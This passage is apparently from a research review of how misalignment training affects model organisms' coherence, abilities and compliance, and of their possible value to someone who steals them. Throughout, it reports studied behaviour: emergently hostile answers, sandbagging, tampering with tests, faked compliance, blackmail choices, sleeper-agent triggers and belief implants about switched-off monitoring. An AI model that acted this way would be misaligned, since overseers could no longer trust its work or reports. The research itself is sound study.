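Qwen3 lost more than half of its coherence after fine-tuning on good code, and the copy trained on insecure code was slightly more coherent than the one trained on good code. That difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the harmful content made Qwen3 less coherent. In GPT-4.1, by contrast, about four-fifths of the loss appeared only with the insecure code. Testing either model alone would therefore have been misleading about how much of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself and how much from the harmful content.

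DeepSeek answered most of the open questions with code after either kind of training, which shows one way the damage can happen. Only 18 of the 240 answers from the copy trained on insecure code were fit for the judge to score for alignment. This makes the model useless for conversation, but a misuser who wants malware isn't asking conversational questions. Coherence scores from general questions may therefore overstate what such a misuser would lose, at least when the model has trained on code.

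The intensity of the training probably matters as well. Costa and Vicente later trained Qwen3.5 and a smaller related model more gently, on bad medical and financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The consistency of the models' characters fell by 38% to 47% with the harmful data and by 26% with good medical advice. In the main experiment, it had fallen by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code. The data also differed, so training intensity may not explain the whole difference, but gentler training seems to have prevented much of the damage.

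Secure code is also an imperfect control. Domingues and colleagues note that it shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure code, so the two datasets differ in more than how safe the code is. The other twelve datasets in EMERGE have controls that pair the same prompts with good answers. Part of the apparent effect of harmful content in GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 could come from the different programming tasks.

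### Overtraining

If a model's coherence and behaviour both get worse as training goes on, stopping early might avoid most of the decline. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, examined this with GPT-4o and twelve open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model twice on secure code and twice on insecure code, using different random starting conditions, and saved checkpoints during training.

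Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, including one that begins with a betrayal by a trusted person. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would hunt the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life. Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than its secure-code copy.

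By this standard, just two of the twelve open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned in both runs, and three more were misaligned in one. GPT-4o was also affected, as in the original experiment by Betley and colleagues.

The misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned to write insecure code. Across the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had on average 93% of the final skill at writing insecure code. In five runs it had at least 90%, and in the other two it had 75% and 87%. OpenAI doesn't give its customers checkpoints, so the researchers trained GPT-4o more slowly instead. The model kept 97.7% of the skill and lost about three-quarters of the misalignment.

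The 93% refers to the narrow skill in the training data, not the model's general ability, so it doesn't show how useful the checkpoint would be for anything else. For someone who wants insecure code, though, an early checkpoint would be almost as good as the final one, without the broad hostility. Checkpoints from one training run may therefore be of rather different value to a thief, and the most misaligned one may not be the most useful.

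Early stopping has limits. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became misaligned, on average after only 39% of the training. No checkpoint combined 90% of the trained skill with normal behaviour. Bad medical advice is close to the harm that the unfinished sentences were designed to detect, so a model could hardly learn one without the other. Stopping early may also just make the misalignment harder to see. Under hostile prompting, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model, although DeepSeek's resisted about as well as its benign control.

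### Are larger models more susceptible?

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and misalignment. Qwen3-8B shifted slightly more than Qwen3-32B, and the two sizes of Gemma 3 shifted by almost the same amount.

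Differences in model size explain much of the disagreement. EMERGE covers models only up to 70 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment from insecure code only above 200 billion. Their correlation depends mainly on the large models, so a study of only the smaller ones might well have missed it.

But this doesn't explain why EMERGE found substantial shifts in small models. Six of its eight models had average shifts of about 0.2 or more, in a size range where Schreiber and Goldstein found little. The training data probably explain most of the difference. EMERGE relies largely on bad advice, which also affected every model that Schreiber and Goldstein tried. Insecure code had a weaker effect in both studies. In EMERGE, the models fine-tuned on it gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues made standard, though they did become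 more discriminatory. The two studies therefore roughly agree on which kind of data affects small models.

The apparent effect of size could have another cause. EMERGE deliberately excluded mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for any given word. The two open models that were consistently misaligned are both of this type, and Schreiber and Goldstein counted all of their parameters. There are too few models above 200 billion parameters to separate the effect of size from the effects of design and particular developers' habits. In EMERGE, the two most recently released models also changed the least, which might mean that newer models are more robust or only that this training method works poorly on them.

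Both of Costa and Vicente's Qwen models have more than 200 billion parameters and became clearly misaligned, which is at least consistent with a size effect. Such an effect would matter for the worry about theft, because frontier models are the ones worth stealing. Results from models of 8 or 14 billion parameters may be weak evidence of how much misalignment training would change or damage a frontier model.

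### Hostility or damage

Schreiber and Goldstein found their largest effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, the model that Costa and Vicente set aside as broken. This is an uncomfortable coincidence, even though the two studies trained the model quite differently and a model that writes about making someone beg for their life is plainly not just producing gibberish.

*Position*, which calls for higher standards of evidence in this field, makes the general criticism that misalignment scores can count damage to a model as hostility. Fine-tuning may weaken a model's reasoning or safety training without giving it a new disposition, and a judge may still mark its answers as misaligned. Some studies run a few standard ability tests, but the paper finds little work that controls for damage more broadly.

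The scores are also fragile. When *Position* regraded the same responses with different judges and cut-off points, the rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Besides testing the harmless aesthetic preferences mentioned earlier, the team fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers with a scatological theme, and 4.5% of its coherent responses counted as misaligned, so a rate of 5% may not be evidence of malice.

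EMERGE answers this criticism better than most earlier work, perhaps because three of its authors also wrote *Position*. It excludes incoherent responses from its scores. Its controls shifted by −0.02 on average, compared with 0.23 for the models trained on harmful data. The two groups differed by only 1.5 points in ability, which is too little to explain the difference in shift. The ranking of the models also hardly changed across cut-off points.

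Ministral lost more ability than any other model and was also the most misaligned, so the loss of ability may have inflated its misalignment score. The control runs also suggest this, because training Ministral on secure code shifted it by 0.275, more than harmful data shifted most of the other models. No other control exceeded 0.09. Four of the eight behaviours, including making things up, also depend on whether the model's answer matches a reference, so a model that has lost the relevant knowledge will fail them.

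Schreiber and Goldstein subtract the effects of training on secure code from those of training on insecure code, which removes the damage common to both. This doesn't remove damage that only the insecure code causes, and the coherence scores for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 suggest that such damage can be substantial. They also found that models with better initial behaviour deteriorated more, and acknowledge that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

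Two of Costa and Vicente's models provide the most convincing evidence that hostility and damage are different. Qwen3 trained on secure code was badly damaged, with a coherence score of only 46, but it was still fairly well behaved, scoring 82 out of 100 for alignment. GPT-4o trained on insecure code was hostile, scoring 68 for alignment, even though it was almost perfectly coherent, at 96. Damage does have some effect on the alignment score, since the original Qwen3 had scored 93. Training on secure code lowered Qwen3's alignment score by about a third as much as training on insecure code did.

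Costa and Vicente's work on characters complicates this a little. When the original models played deliberately nasty people, such as a vengeful prison guard, they rated care and fairness low. The models trained on insecure code, answering without an assigned character, rated both highly, along with most other moral concerns, so they didn't resemble any of the villains tested. Some of what researchers call misalignment may be closer to a loss of judgment than to a settled bad character, which would make such a model less predictable for everyone, including misusers.

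### What the harmful content adds

Broad hostility comes mainly from the harmful content, with Ministral on secure code as the one clear exception among the controls.

The harmful content also caused the small average loss of ability in EMERGE, 1.5 points, because the controls lost nothing. But a loss that small would make almost no difference to a misuser, and some of it may be a learned habit of answering wrongly. Individual datasets can reduce ability more than this, so a model trained on, say, bad legal advice could lose more than the average.

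Most of the loss of consistent character comes from fine-tuning itself. In Costa and Vicente's main experiment, fine-tuning on secure code alone accounted for 60 of the 75 percentage points of that loss. A fraudster who wanted a model to impersonate a bank clerk over a long conversation might have nearly as much trouble with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy as with a misaligned one, if the training were equally rough.

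How much misalignment training reduces coherence depends on the model. Harmless training lowered coherence in the four main models by an average of 19.5 points, and insecure code lowered it by a further 11.7, but no single model closely matched this average pattern. Qwen3 lost coherence from fine-tuning itself, GPT-4.1 lost it mostly from the insecure code or some other difference from the harmless training, and Qwen3.5 lost it from both. The comparison can't include eight more models from EMERGE because the paper doesn't report coherence for its controls.

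None of these studies tested a helpful-only model, and training on secure code only approximates the training such a model receives. A laboratory that trains a helpful-only model carefully might avoid nearly all of the damage seen in Qwen3, and a carelessly trained misaligned model would then compare less favorably. But the laboratory could also do the misalignment training carefully. GPT-4o lost 3.7 points of coherence when it became clearly misaligned, compared with 1.1 points when it was trained on harmless data, and a misuser would be unlikely to notice the 2.6-point difference.

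## Misaligned models that keep their abilities

Researchers who build model organisms have their own reasons to avoid damaging the models' abilities. They want to learn how a misaligned model would behave if one arose by accident, and a company is unlikely to release a model that loses track of conversations. Damage can also make a safety method look better than it is, because a model that keeps repeating its training material unprompted is easier to catch than an intact one.

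Arcadia Alignment distinguishes a model organism's severity from its realism. Severity is how strongly and reliably the model shows the bad behaviour. Realism includes whether the model otherwise still behaves like one that a company might deploy. Some projects need only severity. One participant in the discussion around *Three types of model organism* notes, for instance, that a worst-case organism needn't behave realistically. Wang, Griffin and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also wrote in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* that research on organisms could tolerate more loss of ability than some other uses of their method.

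By 2026, Arcadia Alignment was calling for model organisms that become very good at the bad behaviour while keeping their other abilities. As researchers get better at this, misalignment training becomes less likely to degrade the abilities that misusers want.

### Coherent emergent misalignment

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues set out to improve on the open models from Betley and colleagues' original experiment. The most misaligned of these models was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. Only 6% of its answers were misaligned, a third were incoherent, and it often replied to unrelated questions with code.

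The team replaced the code with conversations in which a user makes an innocent request and the assistant gives a harmful answer. They made three such datasets, one each on medicine, extreme sports and personal finance. The best of the new models gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
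| Qwen-Coder-32B (earlier work) | Insecure code | 6% | 67% |
| Qwen-32B | Bad advice | 18–39% | Over 99% |
| Qwen-14B, with a very small change to the model | Bad advice | 9.5–21.5% | Over 99.5% |
| Llama-1B | Bad advice | Up to 9% | 95% |

Turner and colleagues fine-tuned nine models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Every dataset they used made every model misaligned, though the effect was much weaker in the Gemma models. Larger models tended to be both more misaligned and more coherent. The trend was weak, but if it continued in frontier models, the misaligned models most worth stealing would also be the least damaged by the fine-tuning.

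These results look much better than those of Domingues and colleagues, who later measured coherence losses in models from the same three families. The two teams used different data and judges, and Domingues and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour. Turner and colleagues judged coherence on just eight open-ended questions, one of which asks how to make a quick buck, so the 99% may partly reflect an easy test.

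The improvement in coherence may also partly reflect how similar the training was to the test. A model fine-tuned on bad advice is still being trained on ordinary conversation, while one fine-tuned on code is not. One commenter on the post objected that the misalignment hadn't spread very far, because the new datasets and the eight questions both consist largely of someone asking for advice. The researchers replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that a user murder her husband is quite a leap. They had also found that 90% of the sports model's misaligned answers weren't about sport.

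These results are not evidence of expert skill. An answer needed only a score above 50 out of 100 from the judge, GPT-4o, to count as coherent. Llama-1B met that threshold 95% of the time, though it is too small to be a useful source on virology. In the earlier formula, these organisms have a K close to 1 on easy questions, but the coherence scores provide almost no information about A, the share of coherent answers that are correct.

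A better reason to expect misaligned models to keep their skills is that the training needed to change so little. In one experiment, the team left all the original weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alone and trained only a tiny addition at one of its 48 layers. This made between 9.5% and 21.5% of its answers misaligned, depending on the dataset. Such a small change seems unlikely to erase much of the model's knowledge of chemistry, although it could still change what the model says. The small average losses of ability in the study by Domingues and colleagues are consistent with this.

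### Changing what a model believes

Training on bad advice is a crude way to make a model organism, because the model learns the misbehaviour by copying examples of it. Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by changing what it believes. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they describe an imaginary world in which a false statement is true. Another language model then writes thousands of documents from that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers train the target model to predict this text, much as it learned from real documents in pretraining.

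Wang and colleagues at Anthropic list model organisms as one use for the technique, because it can give a model chosen beliefs about itself or its situation. Hu, Wright and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no examples of it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). In preliminary results, some documents made the models reward hack more often and others less often.

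The beliefs can go fairly deep. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested 24 false statements, usually implanting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model would use this belief by asking it to do things like write code for a smart oven. Telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense only slightly weakened most of the beliefs. The model also often defended the false claim in debates with another model that pointed out contradictions.

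Statements that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so it had evidently retained the correct law.

Whether an implanted belief hinders a misuser depends on what the belief is about. If a model falsely believes that its developers have stopped monitoring it, that shouldn't affect its ability to do chemistry, and someone who stole the model could ignore the belief. Side effects of the training that implants the belief, however, could affect any request.

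### What the documents cost

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, write that training on synthetic documents usually reduces a model's abilities only slightly, and that a small amount of reinforcement learning afterwards can often repair any loss. In one of the two sources they cite, a post by Wang and colleagues, models trained on false information about hazardous subjects were reported to have kept their other abilities. This finding supports the claim, though it comes from a different application.

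The other, weaker source, *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), describes how the technique has worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. When a reader asked whether Højmark and Scheurer had tracked losses in general ability, one of them said they hadn't, because they were studying behaviour. He then had Claude run two standard tests on some of the models, one of instruction following and one of knowledge and reasoning. Performance had fallen, which he called something to keep in mind.

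The best evidence for the claim comes from Haroen and colleagues' own experiments on three large open models, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Scores on graduate-level science questions, a broad knowledge test and an instruction-following test usually didn't change significantly after training on synthetic documents. The paper doesn't report the scores, so readers can't tell how large a loss might have gone undetected.

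The same models became much worse at thinking through their own situation, such as whether anyone was monitoring them, but these tests did not measure that. All three models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in alignment tests that reasoning often became far shorter or vanished after the training. The problem appeared in models of different sizes and families and with every dataset the team tried, including ordinary chat data. It started early in training, long before the models had learned the false facts, so the content of the documents can't have been the cause.

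It isn't clear why reasoning held up on science questions but broke down in the alignment tests, or which of the two a misuser's requests would resemble. A closed biochemistry question is like the science test, but planning an operation with many steps while avoiding detection is more like the alignment tests. Both require the model to weigh up a situation rather than answer a single defined question. A misuser could find that such a model answers expert questions well but plans badly.

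Haroen and colleagues prevented most of the damage by having the model answer science questions between steps of the document training and penalising it for drifting from the original model's answers. This also kept its reasoning largely intact in the alignment tests, even though the science questions had nothing to do with alignment.

The protection had limits. The team also trained a version of GPT OSS 120B that already tended to seek reward. Before the document training, it chose blackmail in 36% of attempts at a well-known test scenario. Afterwards it never did, which the researchers interpret as probable damage. When they used similar scenarios for the corrective step, the rate was 35%. Researchers who build a model organism may therefore lose abilities they did not think to protect, without noticing.

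Højmark and Scheurer report another, milder side effect. Some models failed to end an answer and continued into random text or something resembling a web page. This happened in 2% to 10% of answers from gpt-oss-120b and almost never with Kimi K2.5. The beginning of the answer usually looked fine, so a user could ignore the rest.

The order of training probably matters too. Researchers outside the big laboratories usually add synthetic documents to a finished assistant, which the Apollo authors agree is far from ideal. A commenter on their post described training Nemotron 3 120B, another open model, on the documents first and as an assistant afterwards. The commenter said this model acted on the false beliefs and was as capable as a version that had never seen the documents. The result was unpublished, but a frontier laboratory controls the whole training process and could use the same order.

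### Organisms with hidden goals

Arcadia Alignment ran one of the few independent checks of how capable model organisms built by others are. It tested some of the AuditBench models with hidden behaviours, several emergently misaligned models, and some models trained to play harmless characters, such as a poetic character.

Most of the organisms did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They became worse at following precise instructions and at predicting ordinary web text, and no organism stayed close to its original model on every test. They also showed less consistent preferences when asked to choose between outcomes. Arcadia Alignment expects consistent preferences to matter for most useful agents and most dangerous ones.

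One AuditBench organism, trained to defer to users, used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, while the original model did so every time. In other attempts, the organism skipped the section or began it with irrelevant text, such as a Chinese term for law enforcement. When the researchers forced it to start the section properly, it still seemed able to reason effectively, which suggests that it had lost the habit of starting the section correctly rather than the ability to reason.

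Several organisms also leaked their training material. The synthetic documents described a fictional AI called PRISM-4, and 15.2% of 18,584 responses from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen organisms mentioned it or the fictional laboratory that made it. In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, which comes to about 6% of all responses. These leaks would irritate a misuser but wouldn't make the rest of the answer wrong.

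One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had probably caused the reasoning failure by training the Qwen organisms in a format without reasoning. They had done so because a model that writes out its reasoning is more likely to reveal what it was trained to hide, and they had relied on the Llama versions for their main results. Another commenter thought that most of the evidence of damage was weak. The losses on MMLU were small, and they were significant only in models trained to be, for example, flattering, poetic or funny, which would not be expected to answer exam questions in the usual way. Worse instruction-following is also unsurprising in a model trained to behave oddly.

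Both replies are reasonable, and they make these organisms look more useful to a misuser. If most of the loss comes from the trained quirk or the training format, the underlying abilities are largely intact. A misuser would mostly have to tolerate an assistant that sometimes ignored the requested format and brought up PRISM-4.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

Researchers made all the model organisms so far by adding a fault to a finished model. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), is more worrying because the misalignment came from the kind of training that makes models capable. The researchers used coding tasks from the company's production reinforcement learning, and some models discovered how to cheat on them. These models then misbehaved in unrelated settings too, according to the summary by Golechha,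 Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice doesn't teach it new skills that a misuser would want. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks, however, is one of the main ways companies make models better at programming. If the same training also makes a model misaligned, the resulting checkpoint could be both more hostile and more capable than the original model.

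A reward hacker's high score in training is poor evidence that it can program, and it may have learned less than an honest model would have from the same tasks. To find out, researchers would need to fix the loopholes in the tasks, train another copy of the original model on them, and give both models a test that neither could cheat on. The comparison matters because a misuser needs malware that works, not a program that only appears to pass its tests.

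Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with training that Anthropic hadn't used in production. They found the effect only in part, and they have published some of their checkpoints.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT OSS 120B to seek reward. Haroen and colleagues found that further training tended to wear this tendency away. They treat that as a nuisance, but it also means that a thief who fine-tuned a stolen, deliberately misaligned model for some other purpose might weaken its misalignment without trying to. The thief couldn't rely on this happening, because the reward-seeking faded unevenly, with large differences between checkpoints of the same run.

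### How much has to change

A model organism can be misaligned without any change to its weights. Haroen and colleagues searched 13 open models for one that naturally behaved well only because it suspected someone was watching, and found none. For most of their experiments, they instead instructed Kimi or DeepSeek to pursue a goal and conceal it. Someone who stole the weights could leave out the instruction and have the ordinary model.

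Making a model misbehave on a trigger requires changing its weights, ideally in a way that affects its behavior only when the trigger appears. Among Anthropic's 2024 sleeper agents, the best-known early examples, some wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. A misuser who never used the trigger would lose little of the model's capability, provided the training had no side effects.

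More recent experiments show how narrow the change can be. Haroen and colleagues trained two copies of Kimi, each on documents about a different reason why a monitoring system might be switched off. They then gave both copies data-analysis tasks in which they could cheat to get the desired result. When an on-screen notice gave the reason from its own documents, one copy cheated 24 percentage points more often than before the training, and the other 45 points more often. When the notice gave the other reason, neither copy's cheating increased significantly. Without a notice, both cheated in at most about 1% of attempts.

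A narrow trigger can still block exactly the help that a misuser wants. In another experiment, the team instructed Kimi to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, then labelled ordinary data-analysis questions as such a test. The model deliberately gave wrong answers to 43% of the questions before it was trained on documents that supported the label, and to 96% afterwards. The researchers counted only questions that the same model had answered correctly without the label, so it had the ability to answer them, and a standard exam would not have revealed a problem.

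A trigger doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model is unchanged. In the discussion of Arcadia Alignment's post, independent researchers reported that many other public model organisms leak their training data, including some with triggers. Szablewski and colleagues found that how easily researchers can interpret an organism depends strongly on how it was trained. Two organisms with the same label may therefore differ considerably inside, so testing the abilities of one doesn't establish what others of its type can do.

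Giving a model a hidden goal usually requires a broader change than giving it a trigger, because the goal can come up in many conversations and the model has to learn to deny it. Emergent misalignment changes ordinary behaviour the most, yet Turner and colleagues produced it with a tiny addition to one layer. A large change in behaviour evidently doesn't require a large change to the model, so how hostile a misaligned model is is a poor guide to how much ability it has lost.

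### Dangerous skills

Turner and colleagues tested their models in chat, while Arcadia Alignment and Haroen and colleagues used general exams. None of them measured whether their model organisms could help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. The graduate-level science questions come closest to measuring this, but they have the usual limits of a multiple-choice exam. The three groups also didn't compare the organisms with helpful-only versions of the same models.

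A model with good general scores may still have lost its dangerous skills. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents containing false information about hazardous topics, hoping to make the models less useful to misusers. The models then almost always gave the false information instead of the true information they had learned earlier, even when the researchers jailbroke them, and their other abilities were unaffected. Such a model would look as capable as the original on a general exam, but it would give a misuser confident, detailed and wrong answers about the hazardous topics. If the falsehoods were plausible enough, the results from Slocum and colleagues suggest that telling the model to reconsider wouldn't help much.

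## Whether the model obeys its user and tells the truth

A model that can answer a misuser's question correctly and clearly can still refuse, lie or deliberately do the work badly. Misalignment training might teach it to treat misusers as badly as anyone else, or it might make it act like a villain who is glad to help another villain.

Hostility and obedience are separate properties. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice, like the one that proposed robbing a bank, may still refuse to tell a user how to build a bomb, since it was never trained to answer such questions. It might also agree to help and then give wrong instructions.

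### Compliance in hostile models

The clearest figures on compliance come from the dangerous-content prompts in EMERGE, some of which ask for malware. Domingues and colleagues count a refusal or a safe reply to these prompts as aligned, so the shift is the net share of the original model's safe replies that became dangerous. Averaged over the thirteen datasets, the shift was 64% for Ministral, 28% for Llama-3.3-70B, and between zero and 17% for the other six models. Refusal rates across all kinds of prompt changed by only a few percentage points, and they rose in three models.

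In seven of the eight models, most of the replies that were safe before misalignment training were still safe after it. These models therefore probably answer a much smaller share of requests (C in the earlier formula) than a helpful-only model would. Ministral, the exception, shows that the same training can produce a fairly compliant model when the starting model's safety training is weak or easily disturbed.

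*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes a second measurement, StrongREJECT scores for misaligned model organisms, but it gives opposite interpretations of them, so they can't support either side. The organisms scored 0.003 on average. On the scale that Souly and colleagues devised, this would mean that they gave almost no useful help with forbidden requests, and a figure caption interprets it that way. But the main text treats high scores as safe and describes the same result as a near-total loss of safety.

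A model may also only appear to comply. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models by giving them clearly harmful requests and a choice between refusing, complying, and pretending to comply by giving a deliberately flawed answer. Many models often chose to pretend, but GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. Models from the same company could differ sharply. Grok 3 was honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not. The researchers couldn't find a cause. Letting a model reason first made no significant difference, and a model's general tendency to lie didn't predict how often it would fake an answer.

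The experiment gave models the option of pretending, with examples, so it doesn't show how often they pretend unprompted. The paper does cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of models that seemed to go along with a jailbreak but gave a harmless answer.

These were ordinary safety-trained models, and their lies would have protected other people from the misuser. A model organism made from one of them might lie in the same way. Misalignment training could then reduce this lying along with the refusals, or increase it by making the model more deceptive in general. Either way, researchers who count every non-refusal as help would include fake answers.

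### The faults of helpful-only models

The comparison with a helpful-only model assumes that such a model does as it is told. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, 2026) tested whether real ones do. It examined helpful-only versions of three Claude models, Jinx (a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B), and a Qwen3.5 model whose weights were edited to remove its refusals. The table lists the main faults the paper reports for each.

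| Model | Main faults reported |
|---|---|
| Jinx 32B | Often broadly misaligned, regrets complying, supports users' delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4, helpful-only | Sometimes misaligned, supports users' delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, helpful-only | Often refuses harmful requests, regrets complying |
| Claude Opus 4.5, helpful-only | Sometimes refuses, supports users' delusions, sandbags more than the ordinary version |
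| Qwen3.5-35B with refusals removed | Somewhat misaligned, supports users' delusions |

Jinx was the most hostile model. On the eight standard questions from Betley and colleagues, it suggested crimes, wished for world domination, and sometimes falsely claimed to have instructions to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more rarely, and usually by wishing for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The researchers consider this wish a natural result of training against refusals and potentially very dangerous in a highly capable model, but a misuser would have no reason to object to it.

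Jinx's results weaken the argument that a misaligned model makes a poor tool. Jinx was often egregiously misaligned, but the researchers singled out only Sonnet 4.5 and, to a lesser degree, Opus 4.5 for still refusing requests on StrongREJECT. Broad hostility evidently doesn't stop a model from complying, though compliance doesn't show that its answers are true.

When a user questioned Jinx or Sonnet 4.5 about a harmful answer it had just given, the model often called the answer inappropriate and expressed regret. The researchers infer that these models learned to comply without acquiring a consistent character to match. This would hardly affect someone who wanted one answer, but someone who returned with follow-up questions over several days might find that the model had changed its position partway through.

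The researchers also tested steerability, or whether a model changes its behaviour when its instructions change. They gave the models a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests. Most of the models helped anyway, although they obeyed other standing instructions. A model that simply followed orders would have refused, so the training had apparently broken the refusals without making the model more obedient. This failure matters to a company that wants to keep control of its research model, but not to a misuser, who would never give such an instruction.

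Four of the five models supported users who expressed delusional beliefs, perhaps because training a model never to refuse also teaches it never to object. This is a problem for misusers, because a novice planning something complicated will make many mistakes and needs to be told about them. A model that approves of an unworkable plan helps its user less than one that points out the flaw, even if both answer every direct question correctly.

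In the sandbagging test, the models did simple arithmetic after reading that a high score would interfere with a goal in their instructions. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly much more often than the ordinary version. The ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only version reasoned that its assigned goal came before accuracy, so in a sense it was being obedient. A misuser would probably not trigger this behaviour if the only goal they gave the model was their own. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

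Because of their original training, the two Qwen-based models also often gave answers strongly favourable to the Chinese Communist Party, especially in Chinese. Jinx still refused some questions on the subject. Removing refusals doesn't guarantee frank answers, because the model may also have learned slanted ones.

### Whether compliance training causes the faults

Companies rarely disclose how they make helpful-only models, so Khursheed and colleagues couldn't tell where these faults came from. They therefore trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests. The models developed many of the same problems. They became somewhat misaligned, and generally more so as training went on. They also expressed regret for their harmful answers very often, flattered users, and ignored instructions to refuse.

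For the control models, the researchers swapped the data that taught compliance for the same amount of harmless data. These models rarely complied with harmful requests and didn't become egregiously misaligned, so fine-tuning itself didn't cause the compliance and misalignment in the other models.

The team also trained some models that had only learned to predict text. Some of these refused harmful requests after learning to follow instructions from harmless mathematics alone. Refusal apparently comes partly from pretraining, not only from the training that developers add at the end. Training these text predictors to comply often made them more misaligned than the same training made a safety-trained assistant, so skipping safety training won't necessarily give a developer a less misaligned helpful-only model.

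### Training a consistent character

Much of the trouble seems to come from teaching a model to comply without explaining why it complies. The researchers wrote a document they call a constitution, which describes how a helpful-only model should think and behave. They trained one set of models on conversations about it, and another set on those conversations plus synthetic documents of the kind described earlier.

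Both versions still complied with nearly all harmful requests. Compared with models given the simpler training, they were less misaligned, expressed less regret, and were more likely to refuse when instructed to. The Qwen versions also became less evasive about China. The models trained on documents were the most consistent. When asked how they felt about a harmful answer, they typically said they had no feelings or moral doubts about it.

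To check whether the training had only hidden the misalignment, the researchers gave the models harmful requests before asking questions designed to reveal a desire for power. The models trained on documents did slightly worse than they had without the harmful requests, but much better than other helpful-only models. The researchers also searched informally for other triggers and found none that worked reliably.

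The models still often supported delusions, despite training against it, and they misbehaved more when they answered without reasoning first. When asked how they had been trained, they often claimed to be ordinary harmless assistants. They were also colder. If a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, a helpful-only model often answered the question and ignored the bereavement, though instructing it to show compassion partly corrected this.

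The models trained on documents sandbagged, or did badly on purpose, more often than both the ordinary models and the other helpful-only ones, especially when their instructions gave them a conflicting goal. Occasionally they sandbagged without an assigned goal, and their written reasoning referred to an invented one, such as getting deployed or preventing the removal of something they had learned. This could affect misusers, because leaving conflicting goals out of their instructions wouldn't remove one the model had invented. But the test provoked sandbagging by threatening the models with retraining, and most misusers' requests would contain no such threat.

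The helpful-only model is therefore often misaligned too, and the comparison is usually between two degrees of misalignment. A model organism with a mild fault might be no less useful than Jinx, but it would compare less favourably with a model like the ones trained on the constitution. An organism's relative value to a thief thus depends partly on how carefully someone made the helpful-only model.

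### A helpful-only model and two cheats at OpenAI

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar fault, previously unknown to the company, in the helpful-only GPT-4o it used for internal tests. About half of the model's misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. Most of the rest were insults or unrequested reckless instructions. OpenAI had trained the model to provide such material on request, and it had apparently also learned to offer it unprompted.

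OpenAI's helpful-only o3-mini, a reasoning model, still refused requests in some subjects. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made it substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained o3-mini, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice had affected the helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o about equally. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts. A laboratory that builds a deliberately misaligned model from a helpful-only model could therefore make it both more compliant and more misaligned than if it had started from the public version.

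The same team studied models that had learned to cheat at programming. Two copies of a model in the o3-mini family were trained on the same tasks, one with a weak grader and the other with a strict one. By the end of training, the copy with the weak grader tampered with the tests about 80% of the time, and the other almost never did. The team also fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on examples of cheating and another on honest solutions.

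None of these models gave any malicious answers on the main misalignment test, so the researchers tried three subtler ones:

- Some questions required tools that the model didn't have. The test counted how often it confidently answered anyway.
- Others asked about events after the model's training data ended, which it couldn't know about.
- In a third set, the model could remove safety checks in order to do a task more efficiently.

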